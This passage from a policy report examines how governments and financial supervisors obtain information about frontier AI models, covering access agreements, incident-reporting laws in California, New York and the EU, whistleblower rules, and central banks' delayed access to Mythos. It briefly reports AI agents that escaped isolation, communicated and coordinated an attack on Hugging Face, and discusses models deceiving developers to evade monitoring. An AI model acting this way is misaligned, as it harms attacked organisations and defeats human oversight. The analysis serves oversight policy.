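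*Check Before Launch*, by Third Way, a centrist think tank that wants mandatory vetting, emphasises that developers can also leave at any time. The leading US developers have good reason to stay for now, since leaving would look bad and might provoke the government. That incentive would weaken under an administration that cared less, or for a company in enough financial trouble to take the risk. Access can also stop because of a third party. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AISI tested them.

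There is more evidence of the opportunity for favouritism than of favouritism itself. The Center for American Progress describes how an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold up one company's release while letting a competitor's through. Nobody has shown that either has happened. Anthropic, the developer with the worst relationship with the administration, was one of the three that commented on the draft framework, which is hard to explain if the administration simply rewards friends and excludes enemies. But without published criteria, outsiders couldn't tell a corrupt decision from an honest one.

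The administration could fix much of this without a new law. It could publish everything in the framework except the benchmark, list the trusted partners or at least the criteria for choosing them, and give developers written reasons when it asks them for a delay. Developers could promise several months' notice before ending an agreement, which would give officials time to find another way to test the developers' models.

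Officials couldn't use these access agreements to learn about a developer that never signed one, and a future president could end the government's commitments under them in a day.

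## Laws that require developers to report

A state or European law can require information from developers that would never volunteer it, but they only have to report what the law specifies. Suppose a state told AI companies to report "serious incidents promptly". A small startup might not know whether the law applied to it. A developer whose model had broken into another firm's network might decide that the incident wasn't serious because nobody got hurt. If it did report, it might write to the wrong office, or worry that a newspaper could request a copy the next day. If it didn't, it would face no penalty. A workable law therefore has to specify who must report what, to whom and by when, how the recipient must protect the report, and the penalty for not reporting.

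### Sending different facts to different readers

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that the recipients should depend on the kind of information:

- **Development and deployment** covers architecture, training methods, computing power, upcoming training runs and planned uses. Developers would tell only governments.
- **Risks and harms** covers test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. Other developers and independent experts would hear about these too.
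- **Mitigations** covers safeguards, security and internal procedures, including times when they failed. Developers would share these as widely as the risks.

If a model helped someone attack a network, for example, the developer's competitors would learn what the attacker did, but not how the developer had trained the model. Only developers that contribute reports would receive them. This would give smaller companies a good reason to join, but a company far ahead of the others would have less reason, because it would reveal more than they did and learn little from their reports.

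Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, since a new way of making a model safer may also be a valuable training method. They also suggest safe harbours, which shield a company from liability for what it reports. California and New York have adopted only part of this scheme. Under their laws, developers send confidential reports to a state office, but they can't see each other's reports and have no safe harbour.

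### The federal duty that came and went

American developers briefly had a federal reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. His order required developers to tell the government about their training of the most powerful models, who held the model weights, and the results of tests by people posing as attackers. The requirements covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (arithmetic steps), or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that no existing system was advanced enough for the requirements to apply.

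The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, before the rule took effect. Three days later, he ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI development, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months, but state legislators later borrowed its main threshold.

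### Two state laws and a European one

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

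Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. The Act gives few details, so a code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

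| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
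| Internal deployment | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Mostly outside the Act unless the model is for the EU market |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

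The state laws have two tiers. Any developer above the training threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report on internal use. The main penalties apply only to these larger developers. A developer with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model, fail to report an incident, and face no fine under either law.

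For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times New York's. Such a company could treat the state fines as an ordinary expense, although a lawsuit by a state attorney general would be embarrassing.

Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Reports are of little use if developers can falsify them, so this ban may matter as much as the reporting requirements. The ban probably wouldn't stop a developer from publishing an accurate sentence that sounds more reassuring than its private estimate, as Anthropic did when it wrote about how much AI had sped up its research.

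Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which also takes effect in January. Illinois was the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

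### What counts as an incident?

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It has to be one of four things:

- somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means a single event of a specified kind that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage;
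- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone got hurt. In most cases that meet the first three definitions, the authorities would soon know that serious harm had occurred, though perhaps not that AI was involved. Only the last definition is likely to give them an early warning, and it relies on the developer to judge whether the risk has increased enough to require a report.

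The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents shows how much this leaves out. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities with safeguards switched off, according to Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and coordinated the attack. Nobody was injured. OpenAI could argue that the agents escaped their isolation without deceiving the company, though a court might disagree. This is probably why the Institute for Progress concluded that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

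The EU's code is broader. It calls for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. So a developer could have to report the same theft to Brussels but not to California. The EU's rules might still not cover an attack by a model that the developer never intended to sell in Europe.

Kolt and colleagues would have included near misses in reporting, as aviation does. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Pilots who report usually avoid a penalty for unintentional violations. New York could probably move toward near-miss reporting without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider additional reporting requirements.

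Short deadlines help less than they seem to, because they don't start until the developer learns of a possible incident. New York's 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait to finish an investigation before reporting. California's 15 days start at discovery. For example, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false murder tip at most 19 days after discovering it, so even if a 72-hour rule had covered the case, it would have shortened the delay by at most 16 days.

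### Models that stay inside the company

The quarterly summaries are the most original part of the state laws, since they give officials information about models that the public can't use. But a summary may not be due until after a model is announced. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a 42-day period starts at a random point in a 91-day reporting cycle, the chance that a summary falls due within it is 46% (42/91). California also lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule". New York does too, but only if its office agrees.

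A developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It designs and carries out the assessment and decides what goes in the summary. Its published framework must describe how it handles these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight, and it can be fined for not following that framework. But a developer whose framework commits it only to vague assessments can send vague summaries.

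In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the training threshold. The developer can know this before training ends, so the Commission may be the first public body to learn that the model exists. However, the notification doesn't have to describe how the company uses the model internally.

### Reports that managers can't block

All of these duties depend on managers reporting honestly. Whistleblower protection gives officials another source of information. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these employees from making such reports.

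Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share these reports with their directors every quarter, but not with any director the employee has accused. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

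California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a hidden test result has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law protects employees and creates confidential channels for them. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

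Whistleblowers are especially useful when officials can't tell whether a company has run a test, because an insider can tell them that it has. Their effect on what a company volunteers depends on the penalty. In the simple disclosure model, a developer hides every result below twice the cost of disclosing it. Call that cost c, and suppose that an insider exposes a hidden result with probability q, after which the developer bears c and a penalty f. At the threshold T, disclosing and hiding are equally attractive:

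T − c = (1 − q) × T/2 + q × (T − c − f), so T = 2c − 2qf/(1 − q)

If f is zero, the chance of exposure doesn't change what the developer hides, because exposure is no worse for it than disclosure would have been. If c is 0.2, q is 0.25 and f is 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.40 to about 0.07. The penalty in this example is two and a half times the cost of disclosure. For a large developer with a valuable secret, a $1 million fine is probably much less than two and a half times that cost.

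### Can the receiving offices read the reports?

Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs good security, technical competence, the power and resources to respond, and independence. California's Office of Emergency Services deals with earthquakes and wildfires, so it should be good at getting an urgent warning to police and hospitals. It is less suited to assessing a technical summary of whether a model might evade its monitors. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports, but not to review the summaries or hire anyone who could. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, where CAISI could interpret them, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries.

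New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) for this purpose. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The recruit, Marc Gilman, had been the general counsel of a software company (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, in Chinese). A lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that has to write rules, but DIGIT will soon need people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Compulsory fees on large developers cover its running costs, so it should be easier to fund than CAISI.

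A new research centre at the state university in Binghamton may also help. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in backing, and 張 reports that the state wants it to bring together more than 80 researchers and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The researchers could also help with the confidential summaries if DIGIT authorised them to read those.

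The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's own report. The AI Office had more than 100 staff by 2025, although many work on things other than safety. It faces the same competition for specialists as other governments.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many reports these laws have produced. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and its first anonymised annual report is due from 1 January 2027. A count of zero in that report could mean that nothing happened, that developers didn't notice what happened, or that what they noticed didn't fit the definition. New York's first report isn't due until 2028.

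A lawsuit would be much easier to see, because only the attorney general can seek the penalties in SB 53, and would have to do so in court. New York is preparing to enforce its own law, the RAISE Act. DIGIT opened registration for large developers in November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a special AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

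### Cost and conflicting rules

The direct cost of these laws looks modest, because a developer can comply with much of SB 53 through the system cards that leading companies already publish. The more serious complaint is that each state adds its own rules. Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that a second law creates "more friction, not more coherence". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, replies that New York's law harmonises with California's.

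Carnegie is right about incident reports, because New York and California use the same definitions. A developer that meets New York's deadline can send the same report to California on the same day. The objection will get stronger if the laws become less alike. Illinois has added audits, and StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for audits by state-licensed firms, closer scrutiny of how companies develop models, and possible limits on their computing power.

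The federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act days after Trump signed an order targeting state AI regulation, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. That order doesn't override state law by itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that replaces the state laws.

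SB 53 already makes an exception where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If such a contract forbade a developer to discuss a model under review, California might not hear about an incident involving that model. California and New York can also accept a federal reporting system in place of their own if it is at least as strict, though New York would still ask for copies. The White House's voluntary framework probably wouldn't qualify, since it is secret and reportedly has no process for publicly reporting incidents.

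### Box-ticking and leaks

Schuett and colleagues explain that specific rules are easier to enforce but soon become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. They recommend starting with broad principles, provided that regulators closely monitor how companies apply them and urgently build their own expertise. California chose broad principles. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its bill sets no particular standards for disclosures and only asks developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

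*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Broadly worded questions do stay relevant as the technology changes, but whoever reads the answers must be able to recognise an empty one. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers also have a reason to make the framework promise less. An office could counter this by publishing a list of questions that every framework should answer and updating it each year.

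Reports can also leak, and a description of how an unreleased model evades its monitors would interest competitors and spies. Both states restrict access to the internal-use summaries, and both let developers protect trade secrets or security by redacting the documents they publish. A developer that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Keeping the original makes this a sensible compromise, because investigators could still ask for it later.

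### Sharing New York's reports with other states

Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would suit New York unusually well because DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services. The RAISE Act also lets DIGIT share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities", a broader sharing power than California's. A state with no AI law could then learn that a model had attacked hospital software and warn its hospitals.

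Legal protection is the weak point in sharing reports with other states. New York's law exempts a shared report from New York's public records law, but another state's law would presumably cover a copy held there and might allow a journalist or competitor to request it. New York would need to check the law for each recipient or require a confidentiality agreement that is enforceable there.

Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 state offices independently had a 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%. New York could reduce the risk by letting officials read reports on the platform without downloading them, and by sending most states only a short warning without the technical details. Few of those states have anyone who could use the details, and a hospital regulator mainly needs to know which software to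 fix.

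## Central banks and financial supervisors

Bank supervisors have had far more practice than a new state AI office at getting confidential information from private companies. The Federal Reserve can require JPMorgan Chase to provide almost any record. But when JPMorgan became one of the first users of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Fed could not require Anthropic to provide access to the model or anything else.

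### Why financial authorities start further back

Financial authorities supervise companies that use AI but have little or no power over the companies that make it. They oversee banks, insurers, exchanges and payment systems because the failure of one of these can cost people their savings or stop them paying their bills. AI developers generally fall outside this oversight because they don't take deposits or sell insurance. A supervisor can require a bank to explain which tasks it gives a model, how it tested the model and what went wrong. But a bank that rents a model knows little about how the developer trained it, and usually nothing about the developer's next model.

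Testing institutes and security agencies deal with developers directly, but no central bank seems to have an access agreement. The US Treasury is the financial authority that comes closest to having one, because Trump's June order gave it a role in designing the cyber benchmark and running the clearinghouse for software flaws. The Fed is separate from the Treasury and has to ask for information.

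The Fed could also be attacked itself. It runs Fedwire, which banks use to send each other more than $4 trillion on an average day. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them from sending money. A reliable account of what a model can do is most of what the Fed needs to supervise banks, but to find the holes in Fedwire before an attacker does, it needs to run the model on Fedwire's own code.

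US supervisors have also narrowed one source of second-hand knowledge about AI. Their guidance on "model risk" tells banks how to check and document the models they rely on, such as those that predict loan defaults. On 17 April 2026, the Fed and two other bank regulators clarified that this guidance doesn't apply to generative AI or AI agents. Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, said supervisors had applied the old guidance beyond its purpose. Her criticism is reasonable, because a bank can't inspect the training data of another company's language model as it would inspect its own loan records. She expects banks' other risk controls to cover generative AI. Until supervisors decide what those controls should record, banks may give them better documentation of older credit-scoring models than of the newest AI.

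### Mythos reaches the banks before the Fed

Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs to warn them about Mythos on Tuesday 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The speed was partly luck, since many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. But officials could hardly have arranged the meeting without knowing about the model beforehand, so Anthropic's talks with the government had presumably reached the Treasury or the Fed.

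Access to the model spread more slowly. Roughly 50 organisations had it at launch, and Anthropic named only a handful of them, including one bank, JPMorgan. S&P Global reported that Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon later confirmed on earnings calls that they had it too. The Treasury was still seeking its own access a week after warning the banks, according to Semafor.

That same week, finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, and Mythos came up constantly. Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) met on Wednesday 15 April. According to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, they were concerned that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB's main committee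 for monitoring risks, promised that the FSB would share what it had "so that everybody is working with the right information". He said there was no immediate attack or crisis.

Some of the complaints were about competition as well as security. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access to Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Security is a much better reason for urgency, because a bank without Mythos may be easier to break into, which threatens every bank that trades with it. Such a bank may also have to spend more than its rivals on finding flaws, but that is mainly a problem for its shareholders.

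The FSB had little to share, because most of its members didn't have the model either. It can't compel AI companies to provide information or its own members to act, so Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic for information. By 18 May, 33 days after Macklem's promise, Anthropic was preparing to brief the G20's finance ministries and central banks on the flaws Mythos had found, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. An FSB spokesperson told Reuters (2026) that the board welcomed such contact with Anthropic and other firms.

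A joint briefing reaches many authorities quickly and spares a small central bank from negotiating with a developer alone. But the audience has to rely on the company's description of its own product. AISI had tested Mythos in April, so the FSB could have asked it to give a second account at the same briefing.

In early June, Anthropic added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, but the Fed still wasn't among them. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, got full access around 10 June, about nine weeks after the announcement, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Other agencies were also waiting. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agencies' technology chiefs had no clear direction from the White House on how to get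 the model or use it on their networks. The Fed's wait therefore looks like part of wider confusion in Washington, although a central bank had even fewer ways to work around it than a security agency.

Warsh testified on 15 July that he had been asking for access to a range of models for the Fed and other institutions. A week later, *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* reported that it was unclear whether the Fed had since gained access to Mythos, and the Fed declined to comment. There seems to have been no public confirmation either way in the following months.

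### How much did the wait matter?

The Fed probably lost less than the headlines suggest, because many of the flaws Mythos found were in widely used operating systems and browsers, and the Fed could install the patches like anyone else. It could also ask the banks it supervises what Mythos had found in their systems, though not necessarily how Mythos had found it.

The loss mattered most for software that only the Fed uses, such as the private code behind Fedwire. Nobody else will look for flaws in that code, and outside partners shouldn't have a copy of it. After the export controls ended on 30 June, the Fed could have used Fable 5, the more widely released version of Mythos, but Fable 5's safeguards might have blocked some of the work.

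A supervisor also loses credibility if it tells banks to prepare for a tool it has never used. Bowman said banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access. Without access to the model, the Fed couldn't easily judge whether a small bank that also lacked access was in serious danger, or whether ordinary patches and backups would be enough.

### When did British banks get access?

Most of the news reports are consistent, though they seem to contradict each other. By mid-July 2026, a few banks operating in Britain had access to Mythos, most of them part of American groups, while the big British lenders were still waiting for it.

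Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said on 16 April that British financial institutions would get the model within a week. Some later accounts treated this plan as if it had already happened. Ten days later, Reuters' *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) gave a less definite timeline, citing people familiar with the matter who expected European and British banks to get the model "soon", after checks on the rollout.

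In May, Bailey said British banks still had no access to Mythos. He told Bloomberg TV that Anthropic was willing to share the model, but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. This was weeks before the June export controls, so the administration was apparently already delaying access informally. A source told S&P Global that eurozone banks had no access on 8 May either.

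The export controls then made things worse. On 16 June, White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption (Koopman 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Foreign banks did not automatically get access when the controls ended. Anthropic said in mid-July that it had begun to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States but was still coordinating with the US government on wider access.

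The best evidence on who had the model comes from Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and one of the British government's AI advisers for the financial sector. She told Reuters in July that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the local operations of US lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The week before, the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said that big British lenders had no timeline for getting it. If Bailey meant British-owned banks in May, his statement and Rees's are both correct. Otherwise, the American banks' British operations may have got access between May and July. Nobody seems to have published a date on which the large British banks got access.

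The banks had an alternative to Mythos. Retail Banker International reported that OpenAI had offered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model to Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, and that NatWest and Santander were already using it. AISI had found that both GPT-5.5 and Mythos exceeded its forecasts for cyber abilities, so these banks weren't defenceless. But their access still depended on decisions by an American company and, potentially, the US government.

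Britain's authorities were also more confident than their access justified. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April to discuss Mythos and concluded that the industry was "prepared". Most of these institutions couldn't have tested their systems against the model. They may have had good reason to trust their general defences and recovery plans, but not to believe that Mythos would fail to break into their systems.

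### Two surveys of supervisors

Mythos showed how one authority can lack one model. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a broader picture. With partners including the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, the researchers surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities, about 350 financial firms and more than 140 AI vendors. The survey covered 151 countries. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reported these results in April 2026:

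- About two in ten authorities described their own use of AI as advanced, less than half the rate among financial firms.
- 24% collected data on how the industry uses AI.
- 43% had no plans to start collecting it within two years.

The most worrying result is the lack of data. If someone found a way to make a popular model leak the documents it reads, a supervisor with good data could identify the banks that use it for customer files and call them the same day. About three-quarters of the authorities in the survey lack that data and would first have to ask every bank whether it uses the model this way.

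The percentages need some caution because the authorities rated themselves, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Even in a random sample of 130, the 24% figure would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Each authority presumably counts equally, whether it supervises a few small banks or Wall Street. If the largest authorities are more likely to collect data, the share of the world's banking they collect data on is well above 24%. Most of the answers probably predate Mythos, because the report came out only three weeks after the model was announced.

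Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in a study for S&P Global, found a much wider gap in the use of generative AI. They drew on a December 2025 survey of 148 supervisors, conducted with the Cambridge SupTech Lab, and on interviews with officials at six supervisory authorities and one international institution. Only 2% of the supervisors, or about three of them, reported sustained deployment, compared with 30% of financial firms that said they had fully deployed it. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as use:

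| Measure | Supervisors | Financial firms | Firms' rate divided by supervisors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or sustained use of generative AI (S&P Global) | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Also counting limited use (S&P Global) | 18% | 73% | About 4 |
| Advanced AI use (Cambridge) | About 20% | More than twice as high | Over 2 |

The answer categories for supervisors and firms don't match exactly, so the first ratio is probably too high. The two studies also aren't independent, since both rely on Cambridge surveys that may have reached many of the same authorities. Digital Transformation Solutions, which helped write the S&P Global study, owns a technology platform for governments and could benefit if supervisors bought more AI.

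Of the supervisors, 56% said they had limited capacity to oversee technology-driven innovations, and 54% said they weren't well equipped to assess AI tools. These are also self-assessments. An authority might exaggerate its weakness to get a bigger budget, but it otherwise has little reason to do so.

Using more AI would help with some of this. One central bank told Fernández and colleagues that an internal AI agent had cut its reviews of banks' risks from a week to less than a day. Italy's securities regulator cut the time needed to check green bond disclosures from four hours to ten minutes. Staff could spend the time they save on harder questions. But supervisors could not have used any of these tools to find out what Mythos could do to a bank.

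Britain shows why it makes sense to separate these problems. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury of exposing the public to "potentially serious harm" through their approach to AI (Maddock-Jones, *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*). In a letter dated six days before Anthropic announced Mythos, Breeden rejected the committee's claim that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

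The Bank had a fair case on banks' own use of AI. It and the FCA survey the industry every two years, and about 75% of firms in their 2024 survey were using AI. Since May 2025 they have also run a consortium with industry that studies, among other things, the danger of many firms depending on the same few model providers, according to a Bank of England letter. Few authorities in the Cambridge survey had done as much. But when Mythos arrived, the Bank's governor still had to ask a foreign company for a briefing.

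### What financial authorities could do

Most of the options build on something that already exists, but the part that would reach frontier developers is usually missing.

| Option | Already in place | Not yet in place |
|---|---|---|
| In-house AI teams | AI tools and pilot projects at some authorities | AI specialists in most core supervision and stability teams; direct links to banks' AI systems |
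| Shared laboratories | BIS Innovation Hub | A joint laboratory that tests frontier models |
| Offices near developers | Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which has other duties | A dedicated post for following frontier AI |
| Oversight of suppliers | British and EU rules for critical technology suppliers | Designation of AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Agreements with testing institutes | General cooperation within governments | A published right to request tests and receive the results |

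Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada are prominent advocates of **in-house teams**. Since 2024, they have argued that AI could make financial crises unfold much faster, because AI systems can decide within minutes to withdraw money or sell assets. Authorities that need days to understand what is happening would then act too late. Danielsson and Uthemann want AI expertise placed within core financial stability functions rather than in a separate IT department or innovation team. They also propose linking the authorities' AI systems directly to those of private firms, so that an authority could ask how the firms' systems would react to a shock.

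These links could reveal a danger that isn't apparent at any single bank. Suppose five banks use different AI systems, each with an independent 20% chance of selling a certain bond in a crisis. The chance that all five sell is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same system and it reacts the same way at every bank, the chance is 20%, or 625 times as high. An examiner who visited only one of these banks would find a 20% chance of a sale in both cases.

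The links are still a proposal. A bank could connect the authority to a cautious version of its system and use a different version to trade, so supervisors would have to compare the answers with what the bank did when markets actually fell. Even if the answers were accurate, supervisors would learn how banks use current AI but little about what the next frontier model could do.

Hiring the specialists is easier. Bailey said in September that it was time to "double down on expertise and specialism" (Hunt and Koopman, 2026, *Andrew Bailey*). Central banks can hire specialists more easily than most agencies can. The Fed, for example, sets its own pay scales and doesn't depend on Congress for its annual budget, and ten good evaluators would add very little to its spending.

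Those ten people could be more useful in a team that supervises banks' cyber defences than in an innovation team, where they might spend the year building a chatbot for staff. One of them could read that GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's well-defended test network in just over five hours, and ask every large bank whether it would notice an intruder within that time.

Shared laboratories would suit the many authorities that can't afford their own. The BIS Innovation Hub, which has centres in several financial cities, already develops shared technology for central banks. Its Project Noor aims to give supervisors ways to examine how banks' AI models reach their decisions. Project Spectrum uses generative AI to sort product data and estimate current inflation. Both projects could be useful, but neither tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

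A joint laboratory could do that, and developers would get one request instead of 130. But China's central bank is a member of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and one of the BIS Innovation Hub's centres is in Hong Kong. After the June export controls, the US government seems very unlikely to allow an unreleased model into such a laboratory. A smaller group of authorities that already share intelligence would be more likely to get access, but it would exclude many of the countries that most need the help.

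International bodies can spread findings even if they can't test models. The FSB has been working on a report about sound practices for using AI in finance, and Bowman expected a draft in the third quarter of 2026. The IMF could cover frontier AI in its regular reviews of countries' financial systems, but short warnings between reviews would work better. It reviews the largest systems only about every five years, so the next review would come two and a half years after a new finding, on average.

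**Offices near developers** might help financial authorities pick up early hints, as they do for other public bodies, but the Fed's experience suggests they shouldn't expect too much. The Fed has had a regional bank in San Francisco for more than a century, in the same part of the city as some of the leading AI companies, but it was still waiting for access to Mythos in July. The San Francisco Fed could assign a few technical staff to follow frontier AI at very little cost. They would need a clear route to the people in Washington who supervise banks and run payments, and would still need permission to test a model.

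**Oversight of suppliers** would give authorities legal power over developers for the first time. A 2023 law allows Britain to designate technology companies as critical to the financial sector. Regulators can then demand information from them and require them to test their resilience. In July 2026, the government announced the designation of four US cloud providers. Seers reports that Rohit Dhawan, the head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group and another government adviser, suggested that AI companies on which banks depend could also be designated.

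The EU has similar rules, under which its supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A 1962 US law lets bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but it isn't clear how far this power extends to an AI developer whose model a bank rents.

Designation makes sense when many banks rely on the same model. If that model fails, a supervisor needs to know how long it will be down and whether banks can manage without it. In an August letter to the G20, Bailey asked financial institutions to make sure their critical suppliers were resilient (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

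But this wouldn't have helped much with Mythos. An attacker might have used such a model against a bank that had never bought anything from Anthropic. A new model also can't be critical to the financial sector before release, when a warning is most useful, because it has no customers yet. To cover this danger, lawmakers would have to let financial authorities ask what a developer's models can do, as well as how reliable its service is. Developers would reasonably ask why they should answer the same questions separately for banking, energy and health regulators.

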